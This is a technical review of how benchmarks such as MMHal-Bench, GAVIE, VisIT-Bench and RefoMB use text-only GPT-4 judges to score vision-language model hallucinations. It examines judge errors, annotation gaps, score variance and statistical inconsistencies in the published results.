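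GPT-4 rated LLaVA-RLHF's hallucination rate 19 or 27 points lower than LLaVA's, depending on the size of LLaVA. Human raters found a difference of 5 points, or five answers out of 96. GPT-4's errors may explain only part of this gap, because the two teams collected their answers separately and their raters may have applied different standards. But stricter raters alone would have pushed all three rates up, whereas LLaVA's went down. GPT-4's errors may well vary from model to model, which can distort a ranking.

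Answer length is a likely reason. Yu and colleagues point out that most MMHal-Bench questions can be answered in a few words, but models often write more. In one of their examples, someone asks what time a photograph of a kitchen was taken. LLaVA-RLHF answers that it was daytime, then continues for three paragraphs and cites bottles, cups, bowls and a potted plant as further evidence. A person would have no reason to mention these objects, so a judge given only that person's answer would have little to check them against.

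Longer answers, about which the judge has the least information, also contain more hallucinations. Yu and colleagues ran a human evaluation that added 50 requests for long descriptions to the 96 MMHal-Bench questions. Their figures imply that GPT-4V hallucinated in 37 of the 50 descriptions, compared with 30 of the 96 MMHal-Bench answers.

### A true detail counted as a hallucination

In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) reviewed MMHal-Bench results by hand after getting unexpected scores. When they compared two models, they disagreed with GPT-4's score in 21 of 96 cases, or 22%. With so few cases, the confidence interval is wide, from about 14% to 30%. The rate is not directly comparable with the 6% disagreement that Sun and colleagues found, because it covers the whole score and not just the yes/no verdict. The reviewers often thought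 that GPT-4 had underrated how helpful an answer was.

One question asks how many people are in an image. The judge had this annotation:

- **Object names:** girl, human head, human hair, mammal, dog, person, human face
- **Human-written answer:** there are four people in the image

The tested model correctly answered that there were four people: a man, a woman and two children. GPT-4 marked the answer as a hallucination and rated it 1. The number matches the human-written answer, so GPT-4 must have penalized the description of the people. The object names include a girl and a person but no man, woman or second child, so a judge that treats the list as complete would count them as hallucinated. An equally informative answer without a hallucination earns a 4, so the extra detail lowered the rating by three points, and answering only "four" would have been safer.

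In another case, the judge missed a real hallucination. The task was to compare two views of a backpack, which the human-written answer describes as the inside and the outside. The tested model described a top view and a side view. The image has no side view, but nothing in the text rules one out, and GPT-4 gave the answer a 4.

A longer answer gives the judge more chances to make either mistake. For the picture of the book, the pen and the television, a better model than LLaVA might correctly say that all three objects are there and that the man on the screen is speaking in a park, wears a gray suit and has a mustache. The human-written answer confirms the objects, the man and the park, but not the suit or the mustache. The object names might include a suit, but they would not give its color or connect it to the man on the screen. The answer could get a 5 if the judge accepts these details,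 but it gets a 2 if the judge treats them as inventions.

The risk of a false alarm grows quickly with the length of the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each true detail it can't confirm, independently of the others. An answer with ten such details then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of a false alarm, so a judge could do well on one-sentence answers and badly on long ones.

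Amirloo and colleagues responded by giving the image to GPT-4o and keeping the prompt and annotations the same. They found that the new scores reflected true hallucinations better. They used both judges to compare ways of training LLaVA-1.6, a later LLaVA model, on pairs of better and worse answers:

| Training pairs | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4o, with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.75 |
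| Fixed set of pairs | 3.16 | 3.07 |
| Pairs drawn from the model's own new answers | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Both kinds | 2.83 | 3.10 |

The text-only judge rated the model lower after two of the three methods, while the image-seeing judge rated it higher after all three. A researcher choosing a training method could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same benchmark. But this is weak evidence that seeing the image caused the disagreement, because the judge model also changed and the score differences are small. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points, an average over 96 questions has a standard error of about 0.2. Amirloo and colleagues list the model without extra training at 2.95 in one table and 3.06 in another.

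### High scores for evasive answers

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench. A model that answered every question by saying it cannot tell from the image should get a 3 each time, because each reply is uninformative but contains no hallucination. An average of 3 would have beaten all eleven models in the original results, the best of which scored 2.53, and the hallucination rate would have been zero.

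One of the worked examples encourages leniency toward such replies. The question is where a photograph was taken, and the human-written answer is an airport in Houston, inferred from a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The tested model recognizes an airport terminal but says its exact location cannot be determined from the image. According to the sample analysis, this reply contains no false claim, and a model may express uncertainty or fail to answer directly. That rule is sensible for a hallucination test because penalizing such replies would encourage guessing, but the model's statement that the image doesn't reveal the location is wrong.

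Because of this weakness, Sun and colleagues recommend also running LLaVA-Bench, which penalizes uninformative answers. *AMBER* (2023), a hallucination benchmark that doesn't use a language model as judge, measures both hallucination and how many of the image's objects an answer covers.

Experiments by Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the second measure is needed. They trained LLaVA-1.6 on the human corrections collected by Yu and colleagues. The model's MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.95 to 3.15 with the text-only judge and from 2.75 to 3.26 with the image-seeing one. But its score on LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) fell from 80.9 to 70.6, and the share of known objects it mentioned in detailed descriptions fell from 68% to 64%. The model may have avoided some hallucinations by saying less.

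### A reward model with captions

Results on MMHal-Bench were also the main evidence for the training method behind LLaVA-RLHF. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on their 10,000 human choices between pairs of answers. If the reward model scores the preferred answer r₁ and the rejected one r₂, the predicted probability of the human choice is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), and training raises this probability. They then trained LLaVA to write answers that the reward model would score highly.

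The reward model took images as input but didn't process them well enough to catch every hallucination. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it text as well: five human captions for each COCO image or, for questions from another dataset, three written explanations of the correct answer. They call this method Factually Augmented RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The added text can correct the reward model's errors in interpreting the image, whereas MMHal-Bench's judge has only text to work from.

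In the earlier comparison of training methods, ordinary RLHF improved the 7-billion-parameter model only on LLaVA-Bench. The caption-aided version also raised the model's MMHal-Bench score, from 1.8 to 2.1. Sun and colleagues conclude that the added facts reduce hallucination.

The captions may not explain all of the model's improvement on MMHal-Bench, because the new method includes two other changes that could each have helped. It rewards correct answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and Sun and colleagues also describe a length penalty that is four times as strong for detailed descriptions as for general questions.

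There is a more serious problem with the conclusion. The formula for the average rating makes it possible to separate informativeness from hallucination in the detailed results:

| Model | Average rating | Hallucination rate | Implied informativeness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before RLHF | 1.76 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 7 billion, after caption-aided RLHF | 2.05 | 68% | 1.1 |
| 13 billion, before RLHF | 2.43 | 55% | 1.1 |
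| 13 billion, after caption-aided RLHF | 2.53 | 57% | 1.2 |

At both sizes, the average rating rose while the hallucination rate stayed about the same or rose slightly. By the judge's scores, the models had become more informative but not more truthful. Sun and colleagues don't give a hallucination rate for the model with ordinary RLHF, so the captions may still have prevented an increase that longer answers would have caused.

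## GAVIE: region captions with coordinates

GAVIE (GPT4-Assisted Visual Instruction Evaluation) gives its judge dozens of short captions with coordinates but usually no reference answer. The judge in MMHal-Bench, by contrast, gets a correct answer but little other information about the image. Fuxiao Liu and colleagues wanted to grade open-ended answers to any kind of question without someone first writing the correct answer to each.

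### What the judge reads

The captions come from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,249 photographs that are all in COCO as well. Paid workers described separate parts of each photograph in phrases that average five words. Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Genome*, report an average of 42 region descriptions and 21 objects per image, so the figure of 21 regions that Fuxiao Liu and colleagues give is probably the object count. The printed GAVIE prompt for a photograph of a takeaway meal has 50 captions, including these:

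| Caption | Left edge | Top edge | Width | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| some pieces of chicken | 85 | 149 | 142 | 142 |
| beef cubes with brown sauce | 86 | 151 | 140 | 140 |
| kalua pork | 88 | 150 | 140 | 140 |
| a white plastic container | 19 | 57 | 472 | 472 |
| spoon and napkin in plastic wrapper | 0 | 0 | 135 | 135 |
| tan folding table holding food | 243 | 14 | 182 | 182 |

The top three rows have nearly identical coordinates, so they probably describe one portion of meat under three names. The prompt includes a warning that heavily overlapping boxes may refer to the same object, but it gives GPT-4 no way to decide which name is right.

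In the prompt, the instruction and the answers of five models follow the captions. GPT-4 has to act as "a smart teacher" and give each answer two scores from 0 to 10, with reasons. The relevancy score measures whether the answer directly follows the instruction, and the accuracy score measures whether it is right about the image. Grading the five answers together helps keep the standard consistent, but an answer's score can then depend on the other answers and on its place in the list.

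The table also contains a mistake in the coordinates. All 50 boxes in this prompt are exactly square, which can hardly be right for a spoon, a table and a serving of rice. The boxes in the prompts GPT-4 used to write the questions have ordinary shapes, such as one 35 pixels wide and 83 high for a woman in a long dress. Someone probably copied one dimension into both fields of the judge's prompt. Both printed judge prompts use this one photograph, so the error may be confined to it. If it affected the whole benchmark, the judge had the position of each region's top left corner but not the region's correct dimensions, and would have had trouble with questions about what is above, below or inside something else.

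### Questions from the same captions

The questions come from LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 instructions with answers that GPT-4 wrote for training vision-language models. They cover 16 tasks, from captioning to judging whether a statement about the image is true. The evaluation set has 1,000 items. Some are ordinary questions, while others are misleading in one of three ways:

- **Nonexistent element:** the instruction mentions something that is not in the image. For a photograph of a surfer, GPT-4 wrote a request to identify the interaction between the surfer and the shark.
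- **Wrong attribute:** the instruction describes a real object falsely. For the same photograph, GPT-4 asked about the surfer's pink board, which the captions call white.
- **False knowledge:** the instruction contains a false claim that a model needs outside knowledge to reject.

Region captions give the judge little help on items that involve false knowledge, so for those it compares the model's answer with a reference answer. It does the same for images outside Visual Genome, which have no region captions. GAVIE can therefore do without a reference answer only when people have already written dozens of captions for the image. An average over the whole set combines scores based on different kinds of information.

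Later users have changed the annotation further. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models that process video and sound, uses GAVIE's accuracy score to rate descriptions of videos. Its judge reads one correct caption per video instead of region captions with boxes. ChatGPT wrote these captions from existing annotations, and people checked them. GAVIE scores on AVHBench and on the original set have the same name and scale but measure different things.

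GPT-4 wrote the questions from the same text that the judge reads, as it did for the COCO part of LLaVA-Bench, so the captions usually contain the answer to an ordinary question. Misleading instructions are riskier to judge, because many of them depend on something being absent from the captions.

The surfer photograph has 31 captions, and GPT-4's explanations for its misleading instructions show what can go wrong. One instruction asks for a green umbrella on the beach. GPT-4's explanation is that the captions have no information about a beach, but one of them reads "wave breaking on shore". Another instruction refers to a serene morning sky, which the explanation treats as misleading because a light blue sky does not have to be a morning sky. GPT-4 gave the same kind of reason for rejecting the suggestion that the surfer was performing a complex trick. The captions don't specify the time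 of day or the difficulty of the maneuver, so a model that looked at the photograph and agreed with either description might have been right.

In such a case the judge has no independent information to correct the question writer. GPT-4 can write a "misleading" instruction about a real object that no caption mentions, and the judge would then give higher scores to models that deny the object exists. More captions make this mistake rarer because fewer objects go unmentioned, but they don't help detect the mistakes that remain.

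### What 42 captions still leave out

Although each image has an average of 42 captions, most are about which objects are present. Krishna and colleagues found that about 45% of the objects had at least one attribute, such as a color, size or material. For the rest, the judge has nothing to check a color against. GPT-4 had this problem when it wrote questions and answers about a photograph of elephants beside a river. It wrote a question about whether the baby elephant was gray or brown, then answered that it could not tell without visual data.

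Facial expressions are missing for a different reason. Three workers voted on each caption, which was meant to remove vague, subjective and false ones. Krishna and colleagues give "This person seems to enjoy the sun" as an example of a caption to remove. This rule suits a dataset of visible facts, but it removes most of what a judge would need to assess a statement about someone's mood. GPT-4 wrote such statements anyway. For a photograph of a young man playing a video game, it gave his emotion as happiness and cited his facial features as part of the evidence. The captions list his eyebrow, forehead, glasses and upper teeth, but don't mention a smile. Because Fuxiao Liu and colleagues dropped questions about facial expressions, the evaluation set doesn't test whether models read faces correctly.

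Some captions also passed the vote even though no photograph could confirm them. For example, one caption for the surfer says the picture will soon appear in a magazine.

Fuxiao Liu and colleagues had ten annotators check GPT-4's writing against the images for 500 random items from the dataset. The annotators found that 91% of the instructions suited the image and 85% of GPT-4's answers were acceptable (95% confidence interval about 82% to 88%).

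This check covered the training data, not the judge's scores, but it gives a rough idea of how often GPT-4 makes mistakes when it works from region captions. The judge's error rate could be lower, since checking an answer may be easier than writing one. It could also be higher, because GPT-4 could choose questions that the captions answered when it wrote the data, but as the judge it has to assess whatever the tested models mention.

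### Two scores that measure much the same thing

In their main results, Fuxiao Liu and colleagues compare five existing models with one they fine-tuned on LRV-Instruction. The table gives accuracy scores for the whole set and for each kind of misleading instruction.

| Model | Whole set | Nonexistent element | Wrong attribute | False knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 6.58 | 8.90 | 6.50 | 6.25 |
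| InstructBLIP | 5.93 | 5.50 | 2.18 | 2.38 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 4.84 | 4.20 | 2.46 | 2.57 |
| LLaVA | 4.36 | 2.09 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| MiniGPT4 | 4.14 | 3.72 | 2.57 | 2.30 |
| Multimodal-GPT | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The models' ranking depends on the mix of questions. LLaVA ranks above MiniGPT4 on the whole set but below it on every kind of misleading instruction, and InstructBLIP drops from second place to fourth when the instruction gives a real object the wrong attribute.

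The fine-tuned model had an advantage because it had trained on the same kinds of misleading instruction used in the evaluation. It had also picked up the wording of GPT-4's explanations. When an instruction referred to a painting over a kitchen stove, the model replied that there was "no mention of a painting" in the image, a phrase that fits a list of captions better than a photograph. In the red wine glass example, the judge gave 10 for both accuracy and relevancy to an answer that rejected the instruction because there were no "mentions" of a glass.

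Relevancy should be independent of accuracy, since a false answer can still address the question. The judge did not always score them separately. In the wine glass example, it gave an answer that confirmed the glass only 6 for relevancy, on the grounds that the captions did not mention one. Two models wrongly answered "True" when asked whether it is true that the napkin in the same photograph is wrapped in the plastic spoon, and this time the judge gave them 10 for relevancy and 1 for accuracy.

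The averages suggest that the first kind of grading was common. InstructBLIP's relevancy score falls from 7.22 on nonexistent elements to 2.73 on wrong attributes. Its printed answer to a wrong-attribute question confirms that a woman in blue pants and a pink shirt is sitting on the floor, which is false but fully relevant. On the whole set, the six models rank in the same order by relevancy as by accuracy, so relevancy adds little to the ranking.

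An answer can also score high on accuracy by avoiding the difficult part. One model ignored the wine glass and described the meal as being on a white plate on a dining table, although the captions mention a plastic container and a folding table. The judge still gave the answer 8 for accuracy and 2 for relevancy.

### Three experts and six models

To compare GAVIE with human judgment, three specialists in natural language processing rated answers to 40 randomly chosen items. They saw the images and gave each answer a single rating for both accuracy and relevancy, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent).

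| Model | GAVIE accuracy | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 6.58 | 3.48 | 3.58 | 3.33 |
| InstructBLIP | 5.93 | 3.00 | 2.48 | 2.94 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 4.84 | 2.90 | 2.27 | 2.91 |
| LLaVA | 4.36 | 2.87 | 2.07 | 2.89 |
| MiniGPT4 | 4.14 | 2.61 | 2.23 | 2.58 |
| Multimodal-GPT | 0.91 | 1.90 | 1.05 | 1.38 |

Fuxiao Liu and colleagues conclude that the experts' ratings align with GAVIE but give no correlation. The table is enough to calculate one. When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation simplifies to

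ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Experts 1 and 3 put the models in exactly GAVIE's order, so ρ is 1 for each. Expert 2 reversed LLaVA and MiniGPT4, which makes Σd² equal to 2 and ρ equal to 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. The judge therefore matched the experts' ranking about as well as they matched one another's.

These correlations look stronger than they are, because everyone agreed on the best and worst models, which were easy to identify. Multimodal-GPT often failed to give a usable answer. When asked about some pink flowers, for example, it first repeated the question at length, which a judge could mark down without any information about the image. With first and last place fixed, even a judge that reversed the order of the other four models would get a correlation of 0.43. A judge that ordered those four at random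 would average 0.71 and have a 1 in 24 chance of matching an expert's ranking exactly.

The experts' ranking of the middle models is also uncertain. Expert 3's averages for InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA lie within 0.05 of one another, a total difference of two rating points over 40 answers. Each question showed answers from only four of the six models in the table, so a model may have had fewer than 40 ratings. The questionnaire took about 20 minutes, or 7.5 seconds for each of the 160 answers. Fuxiao Liu and colleagues suggest that people found the long answers of LLaVA and MiniGPT4 harder to evaluate, which seems likely at that speed.

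An earlier version of the paper, which covers five models, gives Expert 3's average ratings as 2.92 for LLaVA and 2.89 for InstructBLIP, which differ from those in the table above. Putting these two figures into the table would lower the expert's correlation with GAVIE from 1 to 0.77. Changing two averages by a few hundredths of a point has this large an effect because the table has only six models.

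It is also unclear which model ranked first. The earlier version describes the team's own model as a fine-tuned MiniGPT4 and the later one describes it as a fine-tuned mPLUG-Owl, but the GAVIE scores and all three experts' ratings are the same in both. Two different models would be very unlikely to get identical averages from four raters, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

The comparison does support the more modest claim that the judge did not exaggerate the fine-tuned model's success. The judge's scores put the model ahead of InstructBLIP by 6.5% of the scale in accuracy and 11% in relevancy, while the experts' ratings put it ahead by between 13% and 37%. People who could see the images also preferred the fine-tuned model, so its high score can't be due only to echoing the captions. But the study doesn't compare the judge's and experts' ratings of individual answers, so it can't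 show how often the judge reported a hallucination that wasn't there or missed a real one.

### A spread too wide for the grade bands

Fuxiao Liu and colleagues also ran GAVIE five times to test its stability. They report standard deviations from 0.65 to 2.46 for accuracy. They also state that an answer's scores varied between runs but always stayed within one grade band (0–2, 3–5, 6–8 or 9–10).

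These two statements cannot both describe repeated scores for the same answer. Within a band of three values, five scores vary most when two are at one end and three at the other, such as 6, 6, 8, 8 and 8. Their mean is 7.2, and their standard deviation is

√[(2 × 1.2² + 3 × 0.8²)/4] = √1.2,

or about 1.1. In the 9–10 band, the maximum is about 0.55. Five of the six reported figures are well above 1.1:

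| Model | Standard deviation | Mean in the stability test | Mean in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 2.42 | 6.60 | 6.58 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.42 | 5.29 | 5.93 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 1.96 | 0.87 | 4.84 |
| LLaVA | 2.37 | 3.80 | 4.36 |
| MiniGPT4 | 2.46 | 3.76 | 4.14 |
| Multimodal-GPT | 0.65 | 4.84 | 0.91 |

Two of the means are clearly swapped. The table lists 4.84 for Multimodal-GPT, the worst model everywhere else, and 0.87 for mPLUG-Owl. The full results in the appendix reverse these two values, which matches the main results.

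The standard deviations most plausibly measure how much a model's scores differ from one question to another. A model that gets some questions right and others wrong will have a wide spread, however consistent the judge is. Multimodal-GPT fits this explanation because it almost always scores about 1, which leaves little room for variation. If this reading is correct, the claim about grade bands may still be true, but the published standard deviations don't support it. If they instead measure variation between runs, the claim is false for five of the six models, and GPT-4 could easily move an answer from "partly accurate" to "minor errors" when grading it again.

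Even that much variation would mostly average out. If each of 1,000 scores had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2.4, their mean would have a standard error of 2.4/√1,000, or about 0.08. This is an advantage over LLaVA-Bench and MMHal-Bench, which have fewer than 100 questions each. But between the main results and the stability test, InstructBLIP's mean fell by 0.64 and LLaVA's by 0.56, far more than random errors of this size would produce over the full set. The stability test may have used fewer or different questions, or the judge's behavior may have changed.

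LLaVA's lead over MiniGPT4 shrank from 0.22, the smallest gap between neighboring models in the main results, to 0.04. These are also the two models whose order Expert 2 reversed. With the two misplaced means corrected, all six models kept their ranks in the stability test.

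## VisIT-Bench and RefoMB: image descriptions written for the judge

VisIT-Bench and RefoMB paid people to write text specifically for a judge that can't see the image, whereas GAVIE's region captions come from a dataset seven years older and weren't written for grading. Each VisIT-Bench question has its own caption, written by someone who knew the question. RefoMB has one long description per image, which has to cover any question about it.

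### A caption for a single instruction

Bitton, Bansal and colleagues (2023) designed *VisIT-Bench* to test models on requests that real users might make. It covers 70 kinds of task, such as planning a home renovation, spotting a hazard or explaining a figure of speech. Of these, 25 are adapted from existing datasets and ten involve more than one image. For each item, crowdworkers earning $18 an hour wrote a caption detailed enough for someone to carry out the instruction without seeing the image.

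One item pairs a photograph of a storefront with the question of whether a wheelchair user could easily go in. The human-written caption describes two portable wedge ramps, one green and one red, against the step at two doorways. BLIP-2's caption for the same photograph was "a sign on a brick wall". GPT-4 answered yes when given the human caption, but replied that it could not tell when given BLIP-2's. Across 150 single-image items, GPT-4 followed the instruction correctly 91% of the time with the human captions and 31% of the time with BLIP-2's.

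GPT-4 answered questions in this experiment rather than grading answers, so the figures don't measure its accuracy as a judge. But a judge told only about the sign and the brick wall would have had no better basis for choosing between yes and no.

A caption writer who knows the question can include the details needed to answer it. In one example, the question is which color of candy is in a bowl but missing from a spoon. The caption lists six colors in the bowl and five on the spoon, so comparing the lists gives the answer, pink. A general caption probably wouldn't include either list.

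GPT-4 then wrote a reference answer from each caption, and workers who could see the image checked it. They accepted 592 of the 678 answers, and the researchers discarded the other items. The workers blamed a lack of detail in the caption for failures in 4.0% of the items and GPT-4's reasoning for failures in 7.7%. Among items with several images, they blamed GPT-4's reasoning for failures in 30%. In one discarded item, the caption gave the positions of the chess pieces, but GPT-4 still proposed a capture that was not available.

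This filter removes bad reference answers, but it also removes questions that GPT-4 gets wrong even with a good caption. GPT-4 would probably be a poor judge of those too, so the benchmark's agreement figures come from questions that somewhat favor GPT-4.

### Agreement on the clear cases

The judge reads the caption, the instruction and two answers, reasons step by step and picks the better answer. It judges every pair in both orders. For comparison, Bitton and colleagues collected about 5,000 human judgments, with five workers voting on each of about 1,000 pairs. The workers chose by accuracy, helpfulness and detail, and could not call a tie. In 690 of the pairs, both answers came from models and neither was the reference.

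All five workers agreed on 336 of these 690 pairs. On those, the methods matched the human choice this often:

| Method | Same choice as the five workers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the caption, no reference answer | 93% |
| BERTScore | 80% |
| METEOR | 78% |
| ROUGE-L | 70% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 60% |

BERTScore and METEOR, like ROUGE-L, are older metrics that score an answer by its resemblance to the reference. GPT-4's 93% has a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 96%, so its lead over them is well outside the margin of error. The last row shows that length alone explains little of what people preferred.

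The 93% agreement on unanimous pairs may understate how well GPT-4 judges. GPT-4 declared a tie in 10–15% of cases overall, and the researchers replaced each tie with a random choice. If it tied that often on the unanimous pairs, the random choices alone would lower agreement by 5 to 7.5 percentage points. So either GPT-4 tied less often on these pairs, or it nearly always agreed with the human raters when it chose a winner.

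But these are the easy half of the comparisons. At least one worker dissented on the other 354 pairs, and 154 of those split three to two. The vote counts imply that two workers picked at random would agree on only 75% of the 690 pairs, so the 93% figure does not estimate how often the judge matches any one person.

Adding the reference answer to the prompt made agreement slightly worse. On the math questions of Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, a reference prevented most of GPT-4's mistakes. A likely reason for the difference is that the caption already supplies the facts, and an open request, such as one for a song title, has many good answers besides the reference. Bitton (2023) reports in *Introducing VisIT-Bench, a New Benchmark for Instruction-Following Vision-Language Models* that rankings were consistent whether or not the prompt included the reference.

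A reference answer may help the judge more when the caption is poor. Lee and colleagues gave text-only GPT-4 a reference answer and a machine-made caption for each of 15 VisIT-Bench questions. Its scores followed human scores slightly more closely than GPT-4V's did, but 15 questions are too few to establish which judge is better.

A judge can choose the better of two answers without checking every detail. In one worked example, the maker of a badly burnt pizza has been called "very talented". The first answer treats the compliment as sincere. The second mentions the burning but lists pepperoni, onion and mushrooms, although the caption describes the toppings as mostly unrecognizable. GPT-4 rightly preferred the second answer and did not comment on the toppings. That is good enough for ranking models, but a benchmark that counts hallucinations would need the judge to address the toppings as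 well.

### The same ranking, with a bigger lead for GPT-4

To rank whole models, Bitton and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win a comparison with probability

1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

The table gives the ratings for single-image tasks and how often each model beat the reference answer. The July figures are from the conference version of *VisIT-Bench* and the September ones from a later revision.

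| Model | Elo, people | Elo, GPT-4 (July 2023) | Elo, GPT-4 (September 2023) | Beat the reference, people | Beat the reference, GPT-4 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reference answer | 1223 | 1370 | 1382 | – | – |
| LLaVA | 1085 | 1106 | 1095 | 26% | 18% |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 1061 | 1082 | 1066 | 27% | 14% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 995 | 1081 | 1087 | 15% | 15% |
| InstructBLIP | 957 | 1011 | 1000 | 12% | 14% |
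| MiniGPT-4 | 893 | 921 | 926 | 15% | 3% |
| PandaGPT | 786 | 826 | 775 | 10% | 3% |

In July the judge ranked all seven models in the same order as people did, a Spearman correlation of 1. However, it put LLaMA-Adapter-v2 only one point ahead of mPLUG-Owl, whereas the human ratings imply that LLaMA-Adapter-v2 would beat it 59% of the time. By September the two had swapped places, which lowers the correlation to 0.96, but the revised paper still reports 1.0.

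The judge rates the reference answers higher than people do. Bitton and colleagues suspect the self-enhancement bias that may also affect LLaVA-Bench, but there are at least two other possible explanations. First, GPT-4 wrote the reference from the caption, so the reference seldom contains anything the caption doesn't support, while a model that saw the picture may well mention details the caption leaves out. Second, workers who had to choose between answers they found equally good picked one arbitrarily, which pulls lopsided results toward 50%. The gap is large for MiniGPT-4 and absent for mPLUG-Owl and InstructBLIP, so a uniform preference for GPT-4's style can't fully explain it.

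### One description for any question

A caption written for a question about wheelchair ramps may not help the judge with a question about the shop's opening hours. For *TouchStone*, a benchmark of 908 questions, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2023) therefore had people write detailed general descriptions of the images. As in LLaVA-Bench, text-only GPT-4 compares each answer with one that it wrote from the description. Its scores matched human judgments on 72.2% of 600 answers, while the human raters' own consistency was 78.4%. Agreement was lower for the stronger models, whose answers future models were most likely to resemble.

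RefoMB, the Reliable Free-format Multimodal Benchmark, takes the general description much further. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, built it to test a training method against hallucination. Their team overlaps with the one that had replaced MMHal-Bench's judge with human raters. RefoMB has 120 images with three instructions each. The team produced the descriptions as follows:

1. GPT-4V describes the image in response to six different prompts. One concentrates on mood and style, for example, and another on listing every component with its shape, position and color. Each asks for at least 700 words.
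2. GPT-4 merges the partial descriptions into one draft.
3. Human annotators, at about $10 an hour, correct errors and add missing details.
4. At least two graduate students verify the result.
5. The description goes through at least three rounds of additions and changes.

The finished descriptions average 706 words. One describes three children at a blackboard, including the sums in front of them, the color of each girl's hair bands and the erasure marks in the corner of the board.

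Even this process leaves mistakes. The description of a family at a pedestrian crossing mentions a silver and white van waiting on the right with two silver cars behind it. A few sentences later, it mentions three white cars driving on the right. These are probably the same three vehicles, described differently in two of GPT-4V's drafts and never reconciled. A judge could take them for three vehicles or six, stationary or moving. Much of the text also consists of remarks on the warmth of family life and the harmony of society, which can't be checked as facts.

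### Scoring against GPT-4V

The judge compares the tested model's answer with GPT-4V's answer to the same instruction. It decides which is more trustworthy, meaning which has fewer hallucinations, and which is better overall.

Unlike MMHal-Bench's prompt, RefoMB's is strict about details missing from the annotation. It defines a hallucination as anything that conflicts with the image description or is absent from it, and tells the judge that the description covers everything in the picture. It makes an exception only for creative tasks such as writing a story. The prompt also offers the judge an imaginary $100,000 tip for each extra hallucination it finds, which may encourage false alarms.

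The judge may have wrongly marked a hallucination in the paper's sample verdict. GPT-4V had described a woman at a desk as facing the viewer. The judge marked this as a hallucination because, in the image description, her eyes are on her book. But a person can face the viewer while looking down, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4V was wrong.

Scoring trustworthiness separately from overall quality helps identify models that avoid errors by offering less. On the 99 instructions used for the main results, the team's 12-billion-parameter model had a trustworthiness win rate of 58.1% against GPT-4V but an overall win rate of 28.3%. With so few instructions, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the lead in trustworthiness is uncertain.

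### Agreement in 96 of 100 comparisons

To check the judge, Yu and colleagues randomly drew 100 pairs of answers from six models on RefoMB and another 100 on MMHal-Bench. A human annotator agreed with the judge's verdict on 96 of the RefoMB pairs and 85 of the MMHal-Bench pairs. The 11-point difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 3 to 19 points).

Better descriptions may not explain the whole difference in agreement between RefoMB and MMHal-Bench. RefoMB's judge compares two answers directly, while for MMHal-Bench the researchers derived a verdict from two separate scores. That produced 34 ties, compared with 9 for RefoMB. When the annotator preferred one of two answers with equal scores, it counted as a disagreement, even if the judge had interpreted both answers correctly.

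RefoMB's annotator also saw the verdict before marking it "agree" or "disagree". People asked to approve a reasoned verdict are likely to accept some that they would not have reached on their own. VisIT-Bench's workers voted without seeing what GPT-4 had chosen, so RefoMB's 96% is not evidence of a better judge than VisIT-Bench's 93%.

### Why not let the judge see the image?

GPT-4V was available when RefoMB was developed, and Yu and colleagues were already using it to draft image descriptions. They still preferred a text-only judge because, they argue, GPT-4V hallucinates when given images, and these errors would carry over into its verdicts. They found that it "always misunderstands the existence and number of objects". They preferred to have people carefully determine what is in each image once, so that GPT-4 only has to compare texts.

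In the team's earlier work, human raters found hallucinations in nearly half of GPT-4V's answers, which supports the premise. The argument is especially strong for RefoMB because GPT-4V is also the competitor. If it counts four people where there are five, it is likely to make the same mistake when it grades its own answer. Because GPT-4V also drafted the descriptions, they prevent this only if the annotators catch the error.

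The paper doesn't test its conclusion, since it doesn't report how often GPT-4V would have agreed with people on the same 100 pairs. *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* (2023) reports more favorable results. On a task of judging text about images, GPT-4V agreed with people in 95% of pairwise comparisons and 86% of single grades, where chance would give 33%. A model can describe a scene unreliably and still identify which of two given descriptions fits it better.

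The objection also concerns only one early model that could see images, and its strength depends on how well the judge perceives them. Later benchmarks moved toward judges that see the images. *VisionArena* (2024) uses a vision-language model as judge. Its ranking of 16 models matched the votes of chatbot users more closely than the ranking from *WildVision* (2024), an earlier benchmark that had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with votes on its own platform.

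### Labor, cost and the details still missing

Each new VisIT-Bench question needs its own caption, whereas new questions about RefoMB's 120 images can use the existing descriptions. Neither paper reports how long the writing took. Suppose a VisIT-Bench caption takes five minutes at $18 an hour, or $1.50, and a RefoMB description takes two hours of combined work at $10 an hour, or $20. With three questions per image, the description costs $6.67 per question, and it is cheaper than separate captions only if the image has at least 14 questions. Both are one-time costs, and every new model can then be graded without human raters.

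VisIT-Bench's captions are weakest when an answer raises something the caption's writer did not expect. The storefront caption does not give the width of the doorways. If a model made the highly relevant point that they looked too narrow for a wheelchair, the judge could not check it. The caption's writer had decided in advance that access depended on the ramps. Quality control would not have caught the omission, because the workers checked whether GPT-4's answer was right, and GPT-4 had relied on the same caption.

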